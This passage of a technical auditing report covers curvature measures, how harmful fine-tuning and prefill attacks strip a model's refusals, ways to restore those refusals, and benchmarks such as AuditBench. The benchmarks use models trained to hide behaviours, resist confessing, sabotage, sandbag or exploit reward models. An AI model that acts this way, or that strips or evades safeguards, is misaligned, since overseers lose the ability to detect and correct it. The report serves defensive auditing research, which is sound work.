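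The local learning coefficient, λ, comes from the statistician Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory. It depends on how many directions affect the loss, and not on how strongly they do. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For small ε, and ignoring logarithmic factors,

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

In the two-weight example, this region is an ellipse whose area is proportional to ε, so λ is 1. If the loss ignored w₂, the region would be a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, and λ would be ½. Each ordinary curved direction adds ½ and each perfectly flat one adds nothing, so 2λ is roughly the number of directions along which the loss changes noticeably. Raising the eigenvalue of 11 to 1,100 would leave λ at 1, so an auditor cannot use λ to determine how small an update would remove a safeguard.

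To estimate λ, the auditor samples weights near their trained values, using the same kind of sampler as Bayesian influence functions, and measures how much the loss rises on average. If the sampler multiplies the loss by 1,000 and the average rise is 0.5, the estimate is 500, which corresponds to about 1,000 directions that affect the loss. The sampler also pulls the weights back toward their trained values, which hides directions with little curvature. The estimate can be negative if the trained weights are not close to a minimum of the chosen loss, which is likely for a loss on refusals.

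For the 70-billion-parameter model, at the earlier rates:

| Measurement | Assumed size | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate along random directions | 3 directions, 20 points each, 80 prompts of 300 tokens with the answer | 0.1 |
| Search for the worst direction | 100 steps of 100,000 tokens | 3 |
| Top eigenvalue | 10 Lanczos steps on a million tokens | 6 |
| Trace | 20 probes on a million tokens | 12 |
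| Local learning coefficient | 2,000 sampling steps of 100,000 tokens | 58 |
| Direct test of safeguards | 30 fine-tuning runs of 250,000 tokens, each followed by 520 prompts | 3 |

Generating answers uses a processor less efficiently than reading text, so the first and last rows could be several times higher in practice.

### The rescaling objection

In 2017, Laurent Dinh and colleagues pointed out that sharpness can change when the network's behaviour does not. Take a two-layer network with one weight in each layer and the output w₂ × max(0, w₁x). Multiplying w₁ by 10 and dividing w₂ by 10 leaves the output the same for every input. If the input is 1 and the target is 1, the loss for positive weights is

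L = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)²

Suppose a model multiplies its input by two weights, a and b, and its loss is (ab − 1)²/2. At (a, b) = (1, 1) the loss is zero, and the Hessian has rows (1, 1) and (1, 1), with eigenvalues 2 and 0. At (10, 0.1) the loss is also zero, but the Hessian has rows (0.01, 1) and (1, 100), with eigenvalues 100.01 and 0. The top eigenvalue is about 50 times larger, even though the model computes the same function at both points. Current language models have similar symmetries. In most of their MLP layers, for example, one weight matrix could be multiplied by ten and the next divided by ten without changing the model's output.

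One reply is to measure each change relative to the size of the weight. Multiplying each diagonal entry of the Hessian by the square of its weight gives 1 and 1 for both networks, so the normalised trace is 2 in each case. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to plots by scaling the random direction in each layer to the size of that layer's weights. Scaling by layer removes the effect of rescaling whole layers, but not of rescaling individual neurons within them.

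Another way to handle rescaling is to measure changes in the model's outputs. Moving the weights from (1, 1) to (1.1, 1) changes the output from 1 to 1.1, and so does the matching move from (10, 0.1) to (11, 0.1). The loss rises by 0.005 in both cases. For a language model, the equivalent measure is the divergence between the original and altered models' token probabilities. In theory, rescaling doesn't affect the local learning coefficient either, but estimates of it depend on the scale of the starting weights because the sampler is pulled towards them.

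Raw sharpness is still useful when the disturbance has a fixed size. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to both weights raises the average loss by 0.01 at (1, 1) and by 0.5 at (10, 0.1), so the second network is more fragile to that noise. A normalised measure is better suited to rounding to a floating-point format, which changes each weight by a fraction of its size. The raw measure is better suited to fine-tuning with Adam, the usual optimiser, which moves most weights by similar absolute amounts. But an attacker who has the weights can rescale them or choose another learning rate, so low raw sharpness is no evidence that a safeguard will survive an attack.

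### How easily fine-tuning removes safeguards

Peng and colleagues moved the weights of four open chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters along random directions. At each point, they asked 80 harmful questions and searched the answers for refusal keywords. Each model kept refusing up to a certain distance and then stopped almost completely. They called this pattern a safety basin. *AsFT* (2025) later formally defined the basin as the region along two random directions where the success rate of attacks stays below a chosen threshold. Sharpness measures curvature at the centre, so it cannot show where the edge is when a basin has a flat floor and a sudden edge.

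Peng and colleagues also proposed a score, VISAGE, which averages the refusal rate over perturbations of up to half the size of the weights. Llama 2 scored 85.3 and Vicuna, another open model, scored 73.3. After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, Llama 2 answered 85% of 520 harmful requests and Vicuna answered 89%. After 100 examples, they answered 95% and 97%. The model with the higher score answered fewer harmful requests, but a meaningless score would also rank two models correctly half the time. In the paper's comparison of system prompts, the same Vicuna model scored 77.4, a difference of about a third of the gap between the two models. More importantly for an auditor, both models lost nearly all their safeguards after fine-tuning.

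Removing the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, lowered one Mistral model's score from 74 to 21. An auditor should test with and without it, since anyone who downloads a model can delete the prompt.

Random directions are a poor guide to fine-tuning because they almost never line up with the few directions that matter. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that the expected damage from a random step is proportional to the average curvature. Suppose a safeguard in a model with 7 billion weights depends on 1,000 directions, each with a curvature of 100. A step of length 1 along one of these raises the safety loss by 50. A random step of the same length raises it by about 0.000007, seven million times less. Peng and colleagues had to plot the loss along the line between the original and fine-tuned weights to show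 a model leaving the basin, but an auditor who has the fine-tuned weights could simply ask that model the harmful questions.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective*, tested three models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters on general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety. All four abilities stayed roughly constant within a basin when the weights moved in random directions, but collapsed in the worst direction at the smallest step they plotted.

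Directions taken from real fine-tuning fell in between. The direction toward Qwen's own later version of its model gave a plot much like that of a random direction. Training on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, gave a narrower basin. Ten training steps on harmful data gave a direction along which the model soon lost every ability and produced only phrases such as "Sure, here is".

Qwen2.5-7B kept a safety score of at least 0.9 out of 1 when Chen and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 to every weight. Ten steps of Adam at a typical learning rate of 0.00002 would move each weight by only about 0.0002. Harmful fine-tuning can therefore make a model unsafe with weight changes much smaller than the random noise it tolerates, so the width of a basin is not a safe limit on how far a customer may train.

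They also derive a guarantee that holds in every direction, for a model with noise added to its weights. If the noisy model has a safety score of p at noise level σ, and fine-tuning moves the weights by a total distance D, the new score is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, the guarantee falls below one half once D exceeds 0.0038. One step of Adam at the learning rate above would move 7 billion weights a total distance of about 1.7, more than 400 times as far. Chen and colleagues call the guarantee loose, and at this noise level it has no practical value for an audit.

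A search for the worst direction also doesn't quite match what the auditor needs to test, because it finds weights that break the model, whereas an attacker wants a capable model that complies with harmful requests. If the search must also preserve general ability, it becomes much like ordinary harmful fine-tuning, so the auditor might as well run the fine-tuning.

### Safeguards that fail later in training

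Later fine-tuning steps may reduce safety even if the first step leaves it unchanged. Springer and colleagues explain this with curvature in the fine-tuning loss, which can bend the training path towards directions where small weight changes harm safety. Suppose training moves one weight, u, at a speed of 1. The loss initially has no slope along a second weight, s, but the force on s grows by 0.1 for each unit that u moves. After time t, s has moved by about 0.05t². If the safety loss has a curvature of 100 along s, the damage is 0.125t⁴, so doubling the training time from 1 to 2 increases the damage sixteenfold, from 0.125 to 2.

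This argument is a good reason not to rely on the first gradient, but the fourth-power law applies only near the starting weights and under specific assumptions about the curvature. The experiments test something else. Springer and colleagues estimated the Fisher matrix, which for language models equals the GGN, from 100 safe answers. They then fine-tuned two models, with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, on seven datasets and calculated an overlap score for each weight change Δθ:

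overlap = ΔθᵀFΔθ

Here F is the Fisher matrix, compressed by random projection. The score is roughly twice the expected change in the model's outputs on the safe answers. When all the weights were trained, the score separated most harmful datasets from harmless ones. The exception was a set of 100 ordinary-looking instructions that an earlier method had selected because their gradients resembled those of harmful data. With LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices instead of all the weights, the score had no clear relation to harmfulness.

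Springer and colleagues present the score as a way to assess risk before deployment. Their formula uses the weight change from a completed fine-tuning run, although they say the score needs only the fine-tuning dataset and the Fisher matrix. Once that run is finished, testing the 70-billion-parameter model directly on 520 questions would take about 0.02 GPU-hours. Replacing the weight change with the first gradient would avoid the run, but their own theory gives reason not to do this.

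*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that safety training lowers sharpness on safety data, and that harmless fine-tuning then concentrates it again in the later MLP layers. This seems to conflict with the claim by Springer and colleagues that alignment depends on a few sharp directions, but both could be true. If safety training changed four eigenvalues from 10 each to 12, 0, 0 and 0, total sharpness would fall from 40 to 12, but all of the remaining sharpness would be in one direction. A single figure for sharpness would not show that concentration, so anyone who measures sharpness should also report the individual eigenvalues and the sharpness of each layer.

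For the direct test, the auditor should fine-tune the model on both harmful examples and ordinary customer data, with several seeds, and measure general ability alongside refusals. Without the measure of general ability, the auditor may mistake a broken model for an unsafe or even a safe one. Peng and colleagues found that an untuned Llama 2 sometimes repeated its system prompt, which their keyword detector counted as a refusal. Full fine-tuning of a 70-billion-parameter model needs at least two servers to hold the weights and optimiser state, but LoRA should fit on one.

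### Using curvature to restore refusals

Fine-tuning may hide a safeguard without destroying it. In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning moves safety behaviour to less influential parts of the weight space. They calculated the loss on each of 330 harmful instructions before and after fine-tuning, then correlated the two sets of losses. The original models gave harmful responses to at most 1.4% of test prompts.

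| Model and fine-tuning method | Correlation of losses | Harmful responses after fine-tuning | After restoration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, LoRA | 0.992 | 21.4% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA | 0.995 | 25.5% | 3.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, LoRA | 0.994 | 24.7% | 1.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, all weights | 0.852 | 52.0% | 22.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, all weights | 0.990 | 42.0% | 10.5% |

On other kinds of data, the correlations ranged from −0.47 to 0.86. For harmful text, the 2025 preprint by Bach and colleagues also gives correlations of 0.77 for a Mistral model and 0.80 for Gemma 2, so the result is less uniform than the published table suggests.

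The table gives reason to doubt landscape similarity as a safety check. Llama 3.1 had a correlation of 0.995 even though its rate of harmful responses had risen from 1.4% to 25.5%. A shift that affects all the losses equally doesn't change the correlation, but even a small shift may be enough to turn a refusal into an answer.

The restoration method raises the loss on harmful text while trying to preserve the fine-tuned skill:

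Δθ = H⁻¹g

where g is the gradient of the loss on 50 harmful examples and H is the Hessian of the loss on data whose performance should stay the same. This is the influence calculation with a different purpose, which is to keep the update small where the useful loss is steep. To approximate the inverse Hessian, Bach and colleagues use L-BFGS, an algorithm that infers curvature from how the gradient changed over about ten recent steps, and they repeat the update three times. (Their pseudocode has a minus sign that would lower the harmful loss if the step size is positive. The equation in the main text has the right sign.)

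With LoRA, this method worked as well as or better than three other safety methods. For Llama 3.1, it left 3.0% of responses harmful, compared with 8.1% for the best of the other three. It took 18.5 minutes and used 49 gigabytes of memory on one H100 for Llama 2 7B, so compute is not an obstacle. Plain gradient ascent on the harmful loss barely reduced harmful responses and damaged general ability.

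These results support the claim that the safeguards are easy to recover, but they don't show that recovery requires curvature, because Bach and colleagues did not compare their method with simply training the model on refusals. When Peng and colleagues mixed 100 safe examples with 100 harmful ones during fine-tuning, the rate of harmful answers stayed at 0.2% for Llama 2 and 1.3% for Vicuna. Their experiment tested preventing the loss of safeguards rather than restoring them, but it suggests that the simpler approach is worth trying first.

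The restored model was also more vulnerable than the original to an attack that supplies the first few words of a compliant answer. This attack succeeded 47% of the time on the original Llama 3.1, 63% on the restored model and 78% after ordinary fine-tuning. An auditor who accepts this kind of repair should repeat the attacks as well as the plain requests.

### Which directions store memorised text

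For a single memorised document, the loss tends to be sharply curved, because a small change in the weights can break an exact recitation. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) found that averaging over many documents reverses this pattern, so the directions that memorised text depends on look flat across the whole dataset. Suppose each of 1,000 documents has a curvature of 100 in a direction of its own and 5 in a direction they all share. The average curvature is then 0.1 in each document's own direction and 5 in the shared one.

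To rank these directions in OLMo 2 7B, whose training data are public, they fitted K-FAC on about 20 million tokens. With the eigenvectors of the two K-FAC factors in U_G and U_A, they rewrote each weight matrix W as

C = U_GᵀWU_A

Each entry of C is the amount of W that lies along one pair of eigenvectors. Merullo and colleagues ranked the entries by the product of the pair's eigenvalues, kept those with the largest products until the products reached 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero. For example, if one factor has eigenvalues 3 and 1 and the other has 4 and 1, the products are 12, 4, 3 and 1. The largest is 60% of the total of 20, so they would keep only that entry. They edited two of the three MLP weight matrices in each of three layers.

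Exact recitation of memorised training passages fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. On famous quotations, which they had not used to choose the layers, it fell to 16.1%. A rival method that learns from examples of memorised text left 60% of the quotations intact. Other abilities suffered to varying degrees:

| Task | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95% to 106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93% to 99% |
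| Facts recalled from memory | 74% to 86% |
| Arithmetic and other mathematics | 66% to 74% |
| Recitation | 3% to 16% |

In one arithmetic problem, the edited model reasoned correctly up to the final sum, then wrote that 20 + 80 + 160 is 220. Arithmetic may rely on memorised sums or on precise mechanisms that few other tasks use, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78% on the names of companies' chief executives but barely changed on some common facts, such as a country's largest city.

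The edit also raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, from 19.0 to 22.8. Merullo and colleagues do not claim that the edit removes memories permanently, since further training may bring them back.

The edit may not require curvature. Singular value decomposition, which ranks the components of a weight matrix by size and needs no data or gradients, performed almost the same as K-FAC on the 7-billion-parameter model, leaving 3.0% of the training passages and 17.5% of the quotations. On a model with one billion parameters, K-FAC did better on quotations, leaving 28% compared with 40% for singular value decomposition.

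For an audit, the bigger limitation is that the method does not identify the memorised documents. The direct test for memorisation gives the model the first 64 tokens of a passage and checks whether it produces the next 48. This needs only one forward pass, because the model would recite the passage exactly if the correct token is its top choice at every position. Checking a million passages takes about 11 GPU-hours on the 70-billion-parameter model. Measuring the sharpness of each passage with ten finite-difference HVPs would take about 60 times as many GPU-hours.

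The recitation test requires the suspect documents. Curvature could help when the company withholds them, because memorised text activates the flat directions more strongly than other text does. In one layer, its average activation in the flatter half of directions was 23% higher. But this is an average over many passages, and an auditor would need to know how often activation strength misclassifies a single passage before treating it as evidence of memorisation.

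### Spectra as a general warning

Granziol and Juarev suggest that developers could monitor Hessian spectra to "flag instabilities, collapse, or domain shift". The claim about instability has the best support. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate of 0.1, training is stable along a direction only if its curvature is below 2/0.1 = 20. At a curvature of 19, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by −0.9, so the distance shrinks, but at 21 the factor is −1.1 and the distance grows.

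Meterez and colleagues restarted training of their 150-million-parameter model from saved checkpoints, with different learning rates and batch sizes, to find which settings made a local approximation of the training process diverge. They concluded that most language-model training happens close to the limit of stability. Curvature sets this limit at large batch sizes, while random variation between batches matters more at small ones.

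This helps engineers prevent failed training runs, but it makes the top eigenvalue harder for auditors to interpret. In the simple case above, halving the learning rate lets the top eigenvalue grow to twice the size. A difference in sharpness between two companies' models may therefore reflect their training settings rather than their safety.

Curvature also describes only a limited stretch of further training. Meterez and colleagues replaced the true loss with a quadratic approximation and continued training from each checkpoint. The approximation predicted the fall in loss to within 10% for a further 8% to 10% of the run when training continued from the 90% checkpoint, but for no more than 2% when it continued from the halfway point. The result from the later checkpoint is encouraging for predictions about small updates, but it concerns the average loss on ordinary text, which might barely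 change even if refusals disappeared.

No published study seems to test whether a general Hessian spectrum can warn of a known safety failure. The overlap score comes closest, but it uses data chosen for safety and a weight change that has already been made. A fair test would be to fine-tune ten copies of one model on harmful data and ten on the same amount of harmless data, then ask analysts to tell them apart from the spectra alone. The analysts should also have to do better than someone who sees only the loss on a set of refusals. For a 7-billion-parameter model, with one 50-step Lanczos run per copy, computing the spectra would take about 60 GPU-hours. Until a test of this kind succeeds, auditors have no basis for treating an unusual spectrum as a safety finding or a normal one as reassurance.

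## Finding hidden behaviour with behavioural tests and interpretability tools

Influence functions can explain a behaviour only after an auditor has found it, because the calculation starts from a measure of that behaviour. If nobody has noticed that a model favours Russia in policy discussions, the auditor doesn't know which answer's gradient to compute. To find hidden behaviours, auditors instead run the model on many prompts and examine its answers, or read its activations. In the largest public comparison, the most successful tools used only inputs and outputs, and none used curvature.

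### Prompting, sampling and investigator agents

A model trained to conceal a behaviour will usually deny it when asked, so auditors change the format of the conversation. With prefilling, the auditor writes the opening words of the model's answer, such as "My hidden goal is to", and the model continues from there. With user sampling, the model writes the user's next message, which can reveal what kind of conversations it was trained on. With text completion, the model continues raw text with no chat format. All three are black-box methods, but many commercial interfaces don't allow them, so an auditor should specifically request access to them.

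An investigator agent is a language model that repeatedly sends prompts, reads the answers, forms a hypothesis and tests it with further prompts. In 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that one such agent, which holds hundreds of conversations in parallel, found seven of ten planted behaviours. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a human working with an agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag two harmless ones. However, nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

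### Tools that read activations

Probes need labelled examples of the behaviour, so they can check for a suspected problem but are unlikely to reveal an unexpected one. A steering vector is a direction in the model's activations, found by comparing the activations for two contrasting texts, such as an honest and a dishonest answer. The auditor adds this vector to the model's activations and looks at how the answers change.

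A sparse autoencoder needs no labels for a particular behaviour. It approximates each activation a as a sum of learned directions,

a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where nearly all the strengths f are zero. Researchers label each direction d by looking at the texts that activate it. If the strongest directions on a harmless question concern AI regulation and criticism of governments, the auditor has a subject to ask about. The logit lens is simpler, since it applies the model's output layer to activations from an earlier layer and lists the words they would predict.

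Newer tools describe a model's activations in sentences. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) instead trains two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, turns an activation into text, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the text alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction.

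### How AuditBench planted its behaviours

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared many of these tools on 56 models with known hidden behaviours. The models were based on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model the same size as the running example, and covered 14 behaviours, including flattering users, inventing citations, opposing AI regulation and favouring Russia's geopolitical interests.

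They planted each behaviour in two ways. Some models learned from 6,000 chat transcripts, half of which demonstrated the behaviour. Others learned from 40,000 synthetic documents, such as reports of fictional tests in which researchers had observed it.

Many of the resulting models confessed when asked, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained them to resist confessing. An automated attacker extracted confessions, and another model rewrote the answers to remove them. Half the models then learned to imitate the rewritten answers through ordinary fine-tuning. The other half were trained with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which also penalises the original confessions and proved more effective. Fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of resistance training give 56 models.

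The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target and usually had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it had to make ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them described the planted behaviour. Each combination of tool and model had 16 runs.

### Success rates by tool and training method

| Extra tool | Access | Average success |
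|---|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | Black-box | 51.6% |
| None (chat only) | Black-box | 35.5% |
| The same three methods without scaffolding | Black-box | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an open-source auditing agent | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

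In the scaffolded versions, another model writes up to 100 varied inputs at a time and the investigator reads all the results. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without this help, the investigator never used it.

The best tool, scaffolded text completion, worked much better on document-trained models than on transcript-trained ones. It succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with ordinary resistance training, and in 82.6% on those with KTO. Its overall average was 58%, which implies a success rate of only about 31% on transcript-trained models. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour tends to reproduce them when asked to continue raw text, so this tool was particularly well suited to the document-trained half of the benchmark.

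White-box tools also depended on the training method:

| How the model learned the behaviour | Resistance training | Effect of white-box tools, compared with chat only |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Fine-tuning | Up from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Transcripts | Fine-tuning | Less than 1 percentage point |
| Documents | KTO | Down 3.5 points |
| Transcripts | KTO | Down 3.8 points |

These are averages over five tools, one of which, steering towards honesty, made results worse. In the first row it scored about 11 points below chat alone, so the other four must have averaged about 51%. Activation oracles and a steering vector derived from prefills did best, while sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little. An auditor who chose the better white-box tools could expect better results than these averages, but still worse than those from scaffolded text completion on the same models.

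A tool can also distract the investigator. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads. The sparse autoencoder found features about competitive programming in a model that cheats by writing the expected test results into its code, but the investigator kept asking general coding questions. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. A more capable investigator, or an experienced human, might narrow it.

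Different tools found different behaviours. On one model that opposed AI regulation, chat alone found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs, the sparse autoencoder in 8, activation oracles in 14 and scaffolded text completion in 15. On models that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, no white-box tool helped, but scaffolded user sampling found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs because the models wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. Changing tools after a few failed runs is therefore likely to help more than running the same one again.

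The benchmark does not measure false alarms. Every model had a planted behaviour, and nine wrong guesses carried no penalty if the tenth was right. In a real audit, someone has to check all ten guesses, and the model may have no hidden behaviour.

### What the missing second-order tools mean

None of the tools in AuditBench used gradients, Hessians or influence functions. The white-box tools only read activations or added to them, and the investigator did not have the training data. The results therefore don't show that second-order tools fail, but they also don't justify budgeting for them to find hidden behaviour.

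Sheshadri and colleagues released both the models and their training data, so someone could run the missing test. An investigator that noticed something odd in an answer could request the training documents that most influenced that answer, and the researcher could compare its success with that of an investigator using keyword search. Computing the gradients for 40,000 documents of 500 tokens each would take about 6 GPU-hours per model. But a fair test would have to mix these documents into a much larger ordinary dataset, because every one of them describes the behaviour and an investigator could identify it by reading two or three at random.

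### The hidden-objective exercise of Marks et al.

Training data did help in an earlier exercise. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit the errors of reward models, which score answers during training in place of human raters. The model learned to do whatever reward models supposedly scored highly, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, and to conceal the reason. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four blinded teams that investigated the model found the hidden objective.

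Anthropic later repeated the exercise with automated auditors on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), some interpretability tools had enabled auditors to win by helping them trace the odd behaviour to the training data that caused it. Without that data, auditors won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools, but 12% to 15% of the time with natural language autoencoders.

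The exercise shows how a discovery can lead to an explanation. An auditor can discover chocolate in a recipe for grilled fish just by sampling from the model. This doesn't reveal the model's objective, but the auditor can then search the training data for chocolate and may find a document about reward models that connects it to dozens of other habits. Either an influence function or a keyword search for "chocolate" could do this. Influence functions would have a clearer advantage if the documents responsible for a habit never mentioned it.

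Reading the cause directly from the model is harder. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (*Introspection Adapters*, 2026) trained one small set of added weights on about 600 fine-tuned models with known behaviours, to make each model describe its own. They then attached it to an open replica of the model from the 2025 exercise. Its answers acknowledged 16 of 52 behaviours, compared with 2 without the adapter, but never stated the objective behind them.

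On AuditBench, an investigator with this adapter succeeded in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. It is unclear whether the adapter still leads, because Sheshadri and colleagues later found an error in their KTO data, retrained the affected models and repeated their experiments. The 58.0% for scaffolded text completion comes from the corrected models. The adapter also produces many false reports. It described deliberate underperformance in 15.8% of answers from models that had no such behaviour, and in 33.0% of answers from two models that did.

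### How far to trust text from activations

*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua et al., 2025) reported that its tool matched or beat the best existing interpretability methods on auditing tests. AuditBench's results are consistent with this among white-box tools, but scaffolded sampling did better overall. Activation-to-text tools are most useful when a model's activations contain information that its output does not. For example, Anthropic's autoencoders suggested that Claude suspected it was being tested on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark and in less than 1% of real conversations.

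The explanations can also help an auditor find the training data that caused a behaviour. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and the explanations helped researchers find the data responsible.

Fluent explanations may be wrong in their details. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) tested a released natural language autoencoder and found support in the activations for only about 2% of the specific claims in its explanations. The test also missed most cases of a topic that the activations did contain, so 2% is a lower bound. The general subject was much better supported than the details. Anthropic likewise looks for recurring themes in the explanations and tries to confirm them by other methods.

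Other studies found further problems:

- **Vagueness and copying.** Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, describe answers that are vague or invented. An oracle may also reconstruct the nearby text and answer from that, in which case it gives the auditor nothing that the transcript did not. Better training improved its capabilities only marginally.
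- **Blind spots.** *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) shows that a fine-tuned oracle can learn to ignore a particular concept even though the activations contain it.
- **No stated confidence.** Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways to estimate it. If the auditor can list the possible answers, scoring each one directly works best. For free text, the best guide is how often 20 sampled answers agree.

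Most of these tools are also built for one model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied verbalisers trained on four base models to fine-tuned copies that hinted at a secret word but never said it. The explanations named the word at 14% to 27% of positions, which is often enough for an auditor to notice the repetition. According to the paper, training a new verbaliser for each copy would cost more than the audit.

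Developers are nevertheless putting resources into this approach. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely and now concentrates on safety work that can produce benefits immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating activations into text is proving tractable, and Anthropic already uses it in production monitors. The team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

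One reason for the shift is that black-box monitoring may get worse. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) explains a similar change that Google DeepMind's team had made a year earlier. An outside auditor may therefore find that the developer already has a working verbaliser for the model under audit. Asking to use it will take far less of the budget than training one, but the auditor should first test it on concepts known to be present.

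### Whether planted behaviours are easier to find

All the success rates above come from behaviours that researchers planted. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's activations, so their models may be easier to audit than one whose bad behaviour emerged gradually from varied training. Text completion would also have less to reproduce if a behaviour developed without any document describing it.

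The bias could run the other way for some behaviours. Researchers trained these models to resist questions, which a model that only learned to flatter people would not learn to do by accident. Anthropic's agents and autoencoders have also found unplanned behaviours in real models, but nobody can calculate a success rate from these finds without knowing how many behaviours were missed.

Changing only the training method lowered the average success rate across AuditBench's tools from 51.3% on the easiest group of models to 22.2% on the hardest. An auditor who finds nothing should therefore not quote 58% as the chance that the search would have succeeded. For a model that may be concealing something, 22.2% is a safer assumption, and even that could be too high.

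### Pricing behavioural sampling

To allow for the lower efficiency of generating text, suppose that the 70-billion-parameter model runs at a tenth of the rate assumed for gradients, or 4 × 10¹³ operations a second. Each token takes 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations, so one GPU-hour produces about a million tokens:

| Work | Assumed size | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural sampling | 100 million generated tokens | 100 |
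| A judge of the same size reading the answers | 100 million tokens | 10 |
| Target's answers in 16 investigator runs | 10 scaffolded calls per run, 100 answers of 128 tokens each | 2 |
| Activation-to-text, one position per prompt | 10,000 prompts, 300 tokens per explanation | 3 |
| Activation-to-text, every position | 10,000 prompts of 500 tokens, 300 tokens per explanation | 1,500 |

The investigator adds only 400,000 tokens of its own writing over the 16 runs, plus whatever it reads. The estimates in the last two rows are for a verbaliser that already exists. Training an introspection adapter would take considerably more compute than using one. If each of its 600 fine-tuned models needed 2 million tokens, those models alone would take about 350 GPU-hours.

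A sample of 100 million tokens is about 250,000 answers of 400 tokens. If a behaviour appears in one answer in 50,000, the sample will contain five examples on average, and the chance of missing the behaviour is less than 1%. If it appears in one answer in a million, the chance of missing it is 78%. These figures assume that the prompts resemble those that trigger the behaviour. If the trigger is a password that nobody tries, more sampling will not help.

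Judging the answers can be harder than generating them. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 would produce 250 false alarms alongside the five real examples. At two minutes each, one person would need about eight and a half hours to read them all. Investigator runs leave less to read, but each guess they produce needs testing with new prompts, which also have to be run on an earlier or unmodified model for comparison.

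## Dividing the audit budget

Fitting curvature takes only a small part of an audit's compute. Most of the compute goes to retraining when the suspect fine-tuning set is large, and to computing gradients when the search covers pretraining data. An auditor should therefore ask first whether a result could change the verdict, then whether access and staff are available, and then how many GPU-hours to spend.

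### When a measurement is worth buying

A measurement is worth buying when

chance that its result changes the verdict × value of that change > cost

The value of the change is how much better the auditor expects the new verdict to be than the old one, given the result.

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden behaviour. Releasing such a model would do $7 million of harm, and delaying a harmless one would waste $3 million. Delaying is the better choice if the probability is above 3/(3 + 7), or 30%, so for now the auditor would recommend release.

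An available test detects the behaviour in 60% of the models that have it and wrongly reports it in 5% of those that don't. The chance of a positive result is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 10.5%. After a positive result, the probability of the behaviour is 0.06/0.105, or 57%, and the auditor changes the verdict to delay. Delay prevents an expected $4.0 million of harm and wastes an expected $1.3 million, a net gain of $2.7 million. Multiplying this gain by the 10.5% chance of a positive result gives about $285,000, the most the auditor should pay for the test.

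Auditors will have to guess most of these numbers. Often they won't need them, because no result of the analysis would change the verdict. For example, an auditor might fail a model whatever the source of its behaviour. Tracing the source may still change the remedy, for example if the company could delete 500 documents instead of discarding a whole dataset. The search is then worth the difference in cost between the two remedies.

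*Which LLM for Which Work?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to companies deciding which model should handle which task. Its randomised quality checks cost less than $3, while in one calculation the missing information about quality was worth about $35,000. Better information also helped more than a more elaborate optimiser using the same data. An auditor can similarly waste effort by refining the curvature estimate when the query is badly chosen.

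### How far a weak tool should move the auditor

Bayes' rule gives the effect of a test result on a probability. In terms of odds,
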